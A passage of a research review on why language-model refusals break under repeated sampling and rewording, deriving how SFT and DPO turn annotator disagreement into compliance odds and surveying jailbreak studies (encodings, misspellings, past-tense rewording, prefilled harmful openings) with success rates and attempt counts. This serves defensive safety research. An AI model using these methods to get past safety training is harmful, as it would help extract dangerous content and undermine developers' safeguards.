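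Models used in place of human annotators also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three specialised safety classifiers and found pairwise kappas from 0.47 to 0.66, about the same as between the human annotators in *WildGuard*.

Consistency also depends on the subject of the request. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six model judges, whose safety verdicts were fairly close for requests about violence, crime and similar topics. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other judges, marked most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. This resembles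 Larsen's contrast between copyright and self-harm, where decisions were also less consistent on the less clear-cut subject.

These studies show that disagreement about harm is common, but in all of them except the comparison by Mu and colleagues, people or models labelled existing text. People who write demonstrations for a commercial developer may disagree more or less often.

### How does SFT turn a split into a probability?

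Suppose that a fraction a of the demonstrations for a request comply and the rest refuse. If the model complies with probability q, its average loss is

L(q) = −a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q).

The slope of this function is −a/q + (1 − a)/(1 − q), which is zero when q = a. The loss is therefore lowest when the model complies exactly as often as the demonstrators did. If one demonstration in 20 complies, training pushes the compliance probability p towards 0.05. At that probability, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

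Training loss is much higher for a model that ignores the compliant minority. At q = 0.05, a model that complies 5% of the time has an average loss of 0.199. A model that complied only once in 1,000 attempts would have an average loss of 0.346, because each compliant demonstration would have a loss of −log 0.001, or about 6.9. The same argument holds for responses of any length, since the token losses add up to the negative log probability of the whole response.

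This derivation assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the model sees many demonstrations for the same request. Real datasets rarely repeat a request that often, so the model would usually have to learn the split from similar requests.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe how examples can combine in this way. When a model trains on a response y to a request x, its probability of giving y to another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x):

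ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how much adjusting the model for one request changes its output for another. A compliant demonstration therefore raises the chance of compliance on nearby requests, and a refusal lowers it. On a new request near both kinds of demonstration, the model will have some chance of complying and some chance of refusing.

A model's chance of complying with a request depends on the share of refusals among demonstrations for similar requests, not in the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues mixed 1,000 refusals of harmful requests with 20,000 ordinary demonstrations, so about 5 percent of the data were refusals. Two of their three models still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests, and the smallest refused about 75 percent. If refusal rates had followed the overall mixture, all three would have refused about 5 percent.

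Their results also show that the match is only approximate. While training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they tracked its response to an ordinary question about how hurricanes form. The probability of a refusal rose to about 10 percent in the early and middle stages, although the refusals in the training data were for harmful requests. Refusals had evidently spread to different kinds of questions. Compliance could presumably spread in the same way, so a model's p on a harmful request need not equal the share of annotators who would have answered it.

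### Does the disagreement follow the wording?

The same 5 percent of compliant demonstrations can produce two different weaknesses. In the first case, the disagreement is unrelated to the request's wording. For example, a developer might assign requests to annotators at random, and one annotator in 20 might be more permissive than the rest. Nothing in the request then indicates which response to give, so the model fits the demonstrations best by complying with every version about 5 percent of the time, and resampling works as well as paraphrasing.

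In the second case, the annotators' decisions depend on the wording. They might refuse a direct request but answer one that sounds like a history student's question, even if both answers would contain the same harmful information. A model can then learn to comply with every version of the request that uses wording they accept and refuse all the others, so that only paraphrasing overturns a refusal.

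SFT favours this second solution whenever the data allow it. A model that ignores the wording can't reduce its average loss below 0.199, but one that uses the wording to predict every demonstration can reduce it to zero. Training therefore pushes the model to use any surface feature that separates the compliant demonstrations from the refusals, even if the feature is unrelated to harm, so the model's refusals come to depend on phrasing.

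Real data would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose annotators answer a quarter of the versions 17 percent of the time because of their wording, and the rest 1 percent of the time. The average is still 5 percent, but an attacker who repeats one of the versions answered more often needs four attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 69 for one of the others.

Model annotators could make labels depend on wording even if human annotators did not. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the generator reword each of its responses on regulated subjects ten times while keeping the meaning, and the judges sometimes changed their safety verdicts. The judges usually gave the same label, but partly because nearly all the responses received that label. Agreement was much weaker after correcting for chance. The study reworded responses, not requests, so it is only indirect evidence for a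 boundary that depends on how a request is phrased.

In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, perturbed requests kept succeeding at temperature 0. Random disagreement among demonstrators can't explain this, because a model that gives compliance a probability of 0.05 on every version of a request would refuse every time at that temperature. Demonstrators are also unlikely to have decided whether to answer or refuse based on random spelling and capitalisation, so their contradictory demonstrations can't account for the successes in any simple way.

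### What happens to a minority answer at lower temperatures?

The SFT derivation gives the probability at temperature 1. Many services run at lower settings. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the first token of a response largely determines whether it will be safe, so a useful simplification is to let one token decide between compliance and refusal. If compliance has probability p at temperature 1, the temperature formula gives

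p(T) = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)].

At temperature 0.5, this squares both probabilities and rescales them. A p of 0.05 becomes 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.9025), or about 0.0028.

| Temperature | Compliance probability | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.015 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.0028 | 251 |
| 0 | 0 | never |

Halving the temperature makes resampling about 18 times slower in this example. This would help a provider, but the model can still give the minority answer, and anyone who can set the temperature back to 1 restores that answer's original probability. Lowering the temperature also doesn't help if the model has learned to answer some version of the request every time.

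The calculation depends on all refusals starting with the same token. Suppose instead that annotators wrote refusals in their own words, so the model splits its 95 percent chance of refusing evenly among 95 opening tokens, while compliant answers all start with one token that has the remaining 5 percent. At temperature 0.5, the chance of compliance rises to 21 percent. At temperature 0, the model always complies, because the compliant opening is the most likely token. This example is artificial, and models do tend to refuse with a few stock phrases, but it shows that a lower temperature favours the most common wording, even when the model is more likely overall to make a different decision.

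Under the one-token formula, lowering the temperature also makes compliance more likely for a request that the model usually answers. A compliance probability of 0.95 at temperature 1 rises to 0.997 at temperature 0.5. This may partly explain why Larsen found that full compliance was rarest at temperature 1.

### Why does preference training favour the majority?

Preference training treats the same disagreement very differently. Suppose that a share s of annotators prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and let m be the amount by which DPO has raised the logarithm of the odds of the refusal, compared with the reference model from which training started. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the average DPO loss for this pair is

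−s log σ(βm) − (1 − s) log σ(−βm).

The loss has the same form as the one for SFT, so it is lowest when σ(βm) = s. But σ(βm) is the model's implied prediction of the annotators' judgement, not its probability of refusing. Solving for m shows that training multiplies the odds of a refusal by

e^m = [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β).

The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, and Kumar and colleagues used 0.1. At that value, if 60 percent of annotators prefer the refusal, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.5^10, or about 58, so a modest majority among annotators makes the model almost certain to refuse.

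Classic preference training with a separate reward model has the same theoretical optimum. If r is the reward for a response y and π_ref is the reference model, the best model under a penalty of strength β is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r/β).

A 60/40 split produces a reward gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41. Dividing the gap by 0.1 gives about 4.1, and exponentiating the unrounded value gives about 58 again.

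The table applies the formula to a model that complies 5 percent of the time after SFT.

| Annotators who prefer the refusal (%) | Change in the odds of refusal | Compliance probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | divided by 58 | 0.75 |
| 50 | none | 0.05 |
| 55 | multiplied by 7.4 | 0.007 |
| 60 | multiplied by 58 | 0.0009 |
| 95 | multiplied by about 6 trillion | about 10^(−14) |

If the annotators judging the pairs split as the demonstrators did, with 5 percent favouring compliance, preference training almost eliminates the compliant answer. Even if only 60 percent favour refusing, an attacker would need about 760 attempts for an even chance of getting a compliant answer, compared with 14 before preference training. But if 60 percent prefer the harmful answer, perhaps because it reads as more helpful, the probability of compliance rises from 5 to 75 percent. Preference training amplifies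 whichever view is more common, and responses remain random mainly where annotators are almost evenly divided.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. At β = 1, a 60/40 split would multiply the odds by only 1.5. The formula also assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the data contain many judgements on the same or very similar requests.

The assumption about repeated judgements fails if each pair has only one. The loss for a single pair keeps falling as m grows, so training can push the model without limit towards whatever one annotator preferred. If different annotators judged similar requests, a sufficiently flexible model could learn to consistently refuse one and consistently comply with another. The annotators' random disagreement would then make the model's response depend on wording, which an attacker would find by paraphrasing instead of resampling.

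Real chat models have compliance probabilities far above 10^(−14). Biroli's typical figure was about 1.2 percent. Either training stops far from the optimum, the data cover too few similar requests, or much of the remaining compliance has causes other than a minority of permissive annotators.

### Evidence from OpenAI's preference training

Mu and colleagues found that preference training amplified a skew in their data. They trained a reward model on annotators' ratings of four possible responses to each request. The first chat model they trained with it refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Only a third of the harmless requests in the training data included a refusal with a low rating, so the data contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost the same as helpful answers.

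The safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training set. The researchers fixed the model's refusals of harmless requests by adding a low-rated refusal for every harmless request in the data. The problem came from missing examples rather than annotator disagreement, but it confirms that reinforcement learning can turn a small bias in preference data into uniform behaviour.

In a comparison from the same study, made after the fix, a medium-sized model went from SFT on human demonstrations to reinforcement learning on human ratings. The share of its responses containing forbidden material fell from 9.1 to 0.7 percent, while the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 11.3 to 24.7 percent. I have switched two column headings in the study's table to get these figures. The headings appear to be swapped, because the table as printed contradicts both the text and the study's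 main results.

Harmful responses fell thirteenfold, as one would expect if preference training suppressed a minority answer, and the extra refusals suggest that it also amplified the annotators' caution. But the researchers did not vary how much the annotators disagreed, and the further practice on safety-related requests during reinforcement learning could have reduced harmful responses even if every annotator had agreed.

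## What else makes refusals easy to overturn by trying again?

Chat models still comply now and then, even though preference training should, in theory, remove nearly all the compliant answers that a permissive minority of annotators wrote. Researchers have proposed other explanations. Refusal training may cover too few unusual kinds of text, change little beyond the first few words of a response, or teach a model to react to wording instead of intent. All of these could happen even if no demonstrations contradicted each other.

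### Refusal training covers less than the model can read

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training fails partly because of what they call mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a wide variety of text before chat training, so it can often follow a request written in a code, a rare language or garbled spelling. Refusal training uses far less data, which probably includes few requests like these. The model may therefore understand an unusual request without having learned to refuse it.

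Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests drawn from developers' own safety tests, collecting one response to each at temperature 0. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3 percent of the plain requests, and Claude v1.3 to none. When the requests were written in a standard text encoding, the rates rose to as much as 34 percent for GPT-4 and 38 percent for Claude. As the explanation predicts, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, stayed at 3 percent or less because it usually couldn't read the encoding.

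Best-of-N jailbreaking uses much milder changes. The study's closest equivalents were two spelling distortions, which got harmful answers to between 0 and 16 percent of requests. Since 16 percent is only five of 32 requests, this is weak evidence that poor coverage explains why small perturbations work.

Wei and colleagues also found that Claude v1.3 refused every attack based on role play, and they cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Yet each of the 32 requests got a harmful answer under at least one other attack. The model seems to have learned to refuse harmful requests framed as role play, but not the same content in other forms.

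Ordinary language can also expose the gap in coverage. Andriushchenko and Flammarion overturned refusals with plain English questions about the past. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Bisconti and colleagues on 25 frontier models, in which harmful requests in verse succeeded up to 18 times as often as the same kind of request in prose. Gaps of this kind therefore remained in models released after 2023.

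All this evidence is indirect, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, because outsiders can't see what commercial models' refusal training covered. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims further support for mismatched generalisation, but it also infers the mismatch from successful attacks.

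### Refusals depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, the versions from before chat training. They gave both versions the same harmful answers and measured how much the two differed in their predictions of each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

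D = Σ P(i) × log[P(i)/Q(i)],

where P(i) is the probability that the chat model gives to token i and Q(i) is the base model's probability. D is zero when the two models agree. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

The researchers then supplied the first words of the response. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1 percent when its response had to start with a short apology and refusal. For Gemma 7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A few words of refusal made the base models nearly as safe as chat models. Conversely, when the chat version of Llama 2 had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content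 42.1 percent of the time.

Qi and colleagues attribute this pattern to ordinary training. People who write demonstrations put the refusal at the start, and they have no reason to write half of a harmful answer before declining. Reinforcement learning also provides few examples of recovering from a harmful opening, because it scores the model's own responses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces such an opening.

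*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found the same pattern by counting refusals. Llama 3 8B refused 480 of 800 attack prompts, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens. Only two of the other 322 responses turned into refusals later. The 70-billion-parameter version had 441 early refusals and two late ones.

To see why this helps an attacker who resamples, let e be the chance that a response starts without a refusal and c the chance that such a response turns harmful. The compliance probability is then

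p = e × c.

Suppose the chance of a harmful opening, e, is 0.02, and the chance that the model continues it, c, is 0.421, the rate for Llama 2. Then the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, is about 0.0084, and an attacker needs 82 attempts for an even chance of success. If the model recovered from nearly all harmful openings, p would be far lower, even if those openings were just as common.

Qi and colleagues tried to teach Llama 2's chat model to return to refusing after it had begun a harmful answer. They trained it further on 256 harmful requests and, half the time, placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They tested it by supplying harmful openings and by using an attack from Huang and colleagues that samples responses under many decoding settings. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

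| Test | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied decoding settings, first set of requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied decoding settings, second set of requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

Reducing c from 0.421 to 0.028 in the earlier example would raise the number of attempts needed from 82 to 1,238. The last two rows are the most direct evidence that shallow refusals make resampling effective. But the new training also included ordinary refusals, which the comparison model didn't receive, so those may have caused some of the improvement.

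*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* has a better comparison. Its researchers trained one version of the Llama 3 70B base model with ordinary refusals and another to refuse at any point in a response. Six attacks succeeded 70.6 percent of the time on average against the first version and 8.8 percent against the second. This confirms that the position of the refusal matters, but none of the six attacks was simple resampling, and all the tests used temperature 0.

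Later work suggests that the concentration in early tokens depends on the training method. Kumar and colleagues compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training pairs in stages. They measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response, and between the 20th and 100th tokens the average was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the staged version. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request and commits to a decision before replying. Training changed this model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. However, overwriting the decision could still make a safe reply unsafe, so sampling the wrong decision by chance could probably do the same.

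Models may also have the information they need to stop partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states as they wrote harmful answers and found that the signs of harm grew stronger as the answer got longer. These signs were clear only when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. Ordinary training apparently doesn't teach models to use this information in the middle of an answer.

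In seven models, however, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* could predict whether the response at temperature 0 would be a refusal from the model's internal state at the last token of the request. The predictions scored at least 0.992 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The request had therefore largely settled the odds of refusal before the response began. Shallow refusals explain why a bad opening does so much damage, but something else must explain why certain requests, or certain versions of a request, make a bad opening likely.

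### Models react to wording instead of intent

A model might learn to refuse whenever a request contains words that are common in harmful requests, without learning what makes a request harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this behavior to the form of the training demonstrations. They trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary demonstrations and 256 responses to harmful requests. In one version of the training data, each of the 256 responses opened with a stock refusal and then explained the danger. In another, each response gave only the explanation.

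Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent of the harmless XSTest questions after training with the stock refusals and 71 percent after training with explanations alone. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on AdvBench and rose from 2 to 6 percent on a second test set. The researchers also measured which words in harmless questions most influenced the start of the response. After training with explanations alone, these words carried the meaning of the question in more than 97 percent of cases, while after training with stock refusals they were usually risky-sounding or meaningless.

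Kim and Kim then attached the stock refusal only to responses whose request contained one chosen word, such as "steal". About 51 of the 256 responses included the refusal, and the rest gave only the explanation. They repeated the training for five words and tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word. Each model answered 6 to 16.5 percentage points fewer of the questions containing its own word than the other four models did on average. The smallest gap is only three questions, but all five are in the same direction. None of the 256 responses helped with a harmful request, so the models learned to associate a word with refusal without any contradictory decisions in the training data about what to refuse.

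*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looked for the same effect inside models. It removed the plainly harmful words from harmful training requests and treated the remaining wording as possible triggers for refusal. In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests they accepted.

Perfectly consistent labels can also teach a model to rely on a surface cue. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data of a safety classifier, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests carried the label "unharmful". The classifier learned to associate refusal phrases with safety. It scored 37.7 percent on the study's measure of sensitivity to those phrases, compared with 0.7 percent for control phrases. Because this classifier judges responses rather than writing them, the result shows that consistent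 data can produce such a shortcut, but not that the shortcut causes jailbreaks.

Most evidence that models rely on surface cues concerns models that refuse too much. Jailbreaks depend on the opposite error, where a model fails to refuse because the usual cue is missing. Kim and Kim's results give little support to the idea that learned cues also cause this error. On four sets of jailbreak tests, Llama complied with an average of 21 percent of harmful requests when trained on stock refusals and explanations, and 20 percent when trained on explanations alone. The figures for Mistral 7B were 16 and 15 percent. If cues learned from stock refusals were a major reason that jailbreaks work, removing those refusals should have made more difference.

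Stock refusals may even make resampling harder. In the same study, they made the first token of Llama's response to harmful requests less random, which should leave fewer bad openings to the response for an attacker to find. The jailbreak tests all ran at temperature 0, so they couldn't detect this benefit.

Reliance on surface cues is also hard to tell apart from poor training coverage. A model that refuses a request in prose but answers it in verse may have had no training on harmful verse, or it may recognise harmful requests by words that the poem doesn't use. Relying on the wrong cue is one way a model can generalise poorly.

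### Comparing the explanations with the results

If contradictory demonstrations were the main cause, and the contradictions were unrelated to wording, then refusals should be least stable in ambiguous categories, plain resampling should work nearly as well as perturbing the prompt, and setting the temperature to 0 should largely stop the attack.

The table compares these expectations with those from the other explanations. "Possible" means the explanation is compatible with the result but gives no particular reason to expect it.

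| Explanation | Ambiguous categories are least stable | Perturbing beats repeating | The attack works at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions unrelated to wording | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| Contradictions that follow wording | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Poor coverage of unusual input | Possible | Expected | Expected |
| Refusals that depend on early tokens | Possible | Not by itself | Not by itself |
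| Reliance on surface cues | Possible | Expected | Expected |

The category result holds in the small open models Larsen tested, whose responses to copyright requests were far less stable than their responses to requests about self-harm. The other two expectations fail in the original best-of-N experiments by Hughes and colleagues. With 500 attempts per request, perturbing the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating it unchanged, and the perturbed attack still worked at temperature 0.

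Random disagreement among annotators is therefore a poor explanation for most of the attack's success on those models, and poor coverage is a better one. Shallow refusals probably contribute too, because the model can continue with a harmful answer once a perturbation has changed the opening. This can happen even at temperature 0 if the perturbation makes a harmful opening the most likely one.

### Where the comparison could mislead

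The one successful prediction is weaker evidence than it looks that contradictory demonstrations are the cause, because Larsen had no data on annotators. The developer may have supplied very few copyright demonstrations, or every annotator may have followed a subtle rule that the model learned badly, such as allowing short quotations and refusing long ones. In either case, making the demonstrations more consistent would not help.

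Surface cues could produce the same pattern. Copyright requests rarely contain obvious danger words, and Larsen found that requests with such words tended to get slightly more stable answers.

The two failed predictions have weaknesses too. Hughes and colleagues left out copyright requests, where contradictory demonstrations seem most likely, and plain resampling might have done much better if they had been included. Resampling can work quickly on small models. In Larsen's study, 454 combinations of a model and a request, about 13 percent of the total, had at least one fully compliant response in 20. For half of these, the expected number of attempts before the first success was two or fewer. That figure leaves out every request that needed more than 20 attempts, so it describes only the easiest targets.

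Contradictory demonstrations might also indirectly make a model sensitive to perturbation, even if no annotator's decision depended on spelling. If the demonstrations for similar requests all refuse, a misspelling should rarely matter. If some of them comply, a misspelling may bring the request closer to one of those, and the model may then comply even at temperature 0. Poor coverage would explain why the misspelling shifts the request at all, and the contradictory demonstrations would explain why a compliant answer was nearby.

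Ordinary helpful demonstrations could have the same effect, though. A harmful chemistry question resembles many legitimate ones that developers deliberately train models to answer. Perturbing the harmful question could move the model towards answering it in the same way, even if the training data contained no contradictions. So the attack could work without the indirect route, although that route is also possible.

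### How much of the attack can the demonstrations explain?

Experiments by Hughes and colleagues suggest an upper limit on how much contradictions unrelated to wording contribute. Such contradictions would help plain repetition as much as perturbation, but after 500 attempts, plain repetition had succeeded on only about 5 to 29 percent as many requests as perturbation, depending on the model. If the plain wording is typical of the perturbed versions, these contradictions can therefore explain at most about that share of perturbation's successes. The true share is probably lower, because models also occasionally comply with plain requests for other reasons.

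This limit applies only to the three models in that comparison and to requests outside copyright. Plain repetition worked much better against Llama 2 7B. Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers to about half of their requests with 100 responses each. They suggest that ordinary safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, which describes what repetition exploits but doesn't identify the cause.

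Contradictions that depend on wording could account for almost none of the attack's success or for a large part of it, and the evidence doesn't narrow that range.

A single percentage could also mislead because the causes multiply. In the formula p = e × c, if removing contradictory demonstrations halved e, the chance of a bad opening, p would fall by 50 percent. Recovery training that reduced c from 0.421 to 0.028 would cut p by 93 percent on its own. These percentages add up to more than 100, so they can't be each cause's share of the attack. A developer can usefully ask how far p would fall if the demonstrations stopped contradicting each other and everything else stayed the same. No known study has measured this directly.

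## Would more consistent demonstrations blunt these attacks, and at what cost?

To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on demonstrations that differ only in how often they contradict each other, then attack each copy many times. No known experiment has done this. The closest evidence comes from studies that reversed preference labels, added harmful examples to later training, or taught a model to refuse a wording it had previously failed to refuse.

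### The missing experiment

A researcher would start with a base model that has had no refusal training and a fixed set of harmful requests, each with several demonstrations. In one version of the training data, every demonstration is a refusal. In three other versions, compliant answers replace 1, 5 and 20 percent of the refusals, while the requests and the number of examples stay the same. If each trained model complies at the same rate as the demonstrations it was trained on, as the SFT derivation predicts, plain resampling at temperature 1 should give these results.

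| Contradictory demonstrations (%) | Predicted p | Attempts for an even chance | Predicted ASR@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 69 | 63 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 14 | 99.4 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 | over 99.9 |

Any compliance that remains when every demonstration is a refusal must have a cause other than contradictions between them. The additional compliance in the other three models would show how much the contradictions add.

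The researcher would have to measure resampling and paraphrase attacks separately and vary where the contradictions fall. Compliant answers scattered at random should help both attacks about equally, while those tied to certain wordings should mainly help paraphrase. To avoid training models on dangerous material, the researcher could train them to refuse a harmless topic instead, though the results might not carry over exactly to real harms.

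### Reversing preference labels

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, come closest to this design. They trained models with DPO on safety judgements from PKU-SafeRLHF and deliberately reversed some labels in some runs. They report that their method, which limits the influence of pairs that conflict with the rest, improved on ordinary DPO, especially in those runs. This suggests that reversed labels weaken ordinary DPO. But the study varies preference judgements instead of demonstrations, and its main results don't show how attack success grows with repeated attempts.

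Their main comparison also contains a useful accident. One of the methods they tested, conservative DPO, assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong. If ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, and z measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, conservative DPO minimises

(1 − ε) × ℓ(z) + ε × ℓ(−z).

This is exactly the average loss that ordinary DPO would have if someone reversed a share ε of the labels at random, so comparing the two methods gives a rough idea of the effect of random contradictions. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent, according to one of the study's two judges.

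| Training on PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 44.5 |
| SFT | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.0 | 32.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 61.0 | 45.5 |
| Robust DPO | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Conservative DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all four outside test sets, with both judges and both models. The size of the effect is surprising, because in theory a small minority of reversed labels should hardly matter. At a β of 0.1, a 90/10 split among annotators would still multiply the odds of the safer response by about 3.5 billion at the optimum. Real training probably stops long before that point. Early in training, reversing a share ε of the labels scales the average push towards the safer response by 1 − 2ε, so reversing 10 percent would cut that push by a fifth.

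Robust DPO also assumes that some labels are wrong, but it corrects for them by subtracting part of the reversed loss. The low attack success rates against models trained with it might mean that PKU-SafeRLHF contains many bad labels. But the correction also strengthens the training update on every pair, so it could help even if every label were right.

The SFT result shows the danger of training on a dataset's preferred responses without checking what "preferred" means. Kumar and colleagues audited PKU-SafeRLHF and found that most of its preferred responses are harmful. The attack success rate against Qwen more than doubled after SFT, presumably because the model learned to imitate those responses.

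A few wrong labels can do damage, depending on which examples they fall on. *SAFER* (2025) used features inside a reward model to choose which safety labels to reverse. Reversing 0.5 to 5 percent of the labels substantially worsened the reward model's safety judgements but left its ratings of ordinary chat largely intact. Removing suspect preference pairs improved the safety judgements. The study scored reward models and did not attack a chat model trained with them.

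### Adding harmful examples later

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports the effect of fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, after safety training, on 1,000 examples, some harmful and the rest mathematics problems. With no harmful examples, the model's harmful score was 2.2 on a scale where lower is safer. It rose to 16.2 with 10 percent harmful examples, 57.3 with 30 percent and 71.3 with 50 percent.

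The steep rise shows that compliant demonstrations can quickly undo refusals. But it doesn't show what the same share of contradictory demonstrations would do during safety training, because the new demonstrations with harmful requests all show compliance. They contradict the model's earlier training but not each other.

In at least one setting, adding safe examples to fine-tuning data was a poor defense against the harmful examples in it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safe examples to data in which 10 percent of examples were harmful. The three harm scores were still 15.65, 46 and 84.5, compared with 2.56, 1.5 and 1 for the study's own method, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change certain safety-related tokens.

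### What the cleaned dataset shows

Kumar and colleagues built a cleaned preference set, but their main experiments don't test the effect of cleaning because all the methods use the cleaned data. On requests unlike the training data, standard DPO left an average harmful response rate of 23.5 percent across three models. A schedule that presents easier pairs first and updates the reference model between stages reduced this to 9.9 percent, and cut the average success rate of five attacks from 37.4 to 20.9 percent. Since the data were the same, these gains came from the schedule.

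The standard DPO results are more informative about consistency. Although the filter had removed the contradictory labels that its judge could detect, the models still gave many harmful answers. The harmful response rate was 29.7 percent in categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training requests, compared with 16.5 percent in the others. Removing contradictory labels is therefore not enough when the training data contain few examples of a kind of harm. But coverage doesn't explain everything, since the models gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, which made up only 0.9 percent of the training requests.

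An appendix repeats the experiment with a larger, noisier dataset, BeaverTails. In single training runs with standard DPO, the average harmful response rate for Llama 3 8B was 72.2 percent with BeaverTails and about 24 percent with the cleaned set. For Qwen 3 8B, the rates were 58.5 and about 33 percent. Noise could account for much of this difference. But the two datasets contain different requests, and BeaverTails may also have covered a narrower range of them, since it supplied about ten pairs for each of only 4,617 requests. A fair test would use the same requests and the same number of pairs before and after cleaning.

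### Repairing the past-tense gap

The tense-change study shows what adding refusals can do. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each as a question about the past, up to 20 times. They sampled the rewritten requests and the target model's responses at temperature 1, and counted an attack as successful if any response to a request was harmful. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4.

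| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 | 82 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

The developers of R2D2, an open model, had trained it against a different automated attack, but that training evidently didn't transfer. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57 percent of requests, so changing the tense contributed more than repeating the attempt. If every request had a 57 percent chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would have succeeded on 92 percent of them. But 20 attempts succeeded on only 88 percent, so some requests were much harder than others.

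The attack was less successful on harassment, disinformation and sexual content than on hacking and fraud. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the first three categories contain more obvious danger words. They suggest that the future tense may have worked less well because refusal training includes more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or because models have learned to treat historical questions as harmless. Demonstrations that answer questions about the history of crime and war could teach a model to treat such questions as harmless. Some of these demonstrations might contradict refusals of direct requests for the same information, but outsiders can't inspect the data to check.

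The researchers then tried to fix GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal. They tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusals fixed and mixed in different amounts of ordinary helpful conversations to get four proportions. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

| Refusals in the fine-tuning data (%) | Success in 20 past-tense attempts (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
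|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 32 |
| 30 | 0 | 61 |

The repair worked on requests that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning, so the model learned more than a list of forbidden sentences. With 2 percent refusals, GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better than Llama 3 8B on both measures, since Llama refused 19 percent of the harmless requests. Raising the share of refusals from 2 to 5 percent stopped the remaining successful attacks but more than tripled over-refusal. The number of refusals hadn't changed, but the model had fewer helpful examples to balance them, about 7,500 instead of 19,300.

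The zero also comes from a small test of 1,000 attempts, 20 at each of 50 requests. If none succeeded, the average p over those requests could still be as high as 0.3 percent, and at that value an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 231 attempts. A provider facing 10,000 attempts at one request needs a p of about one in a million.

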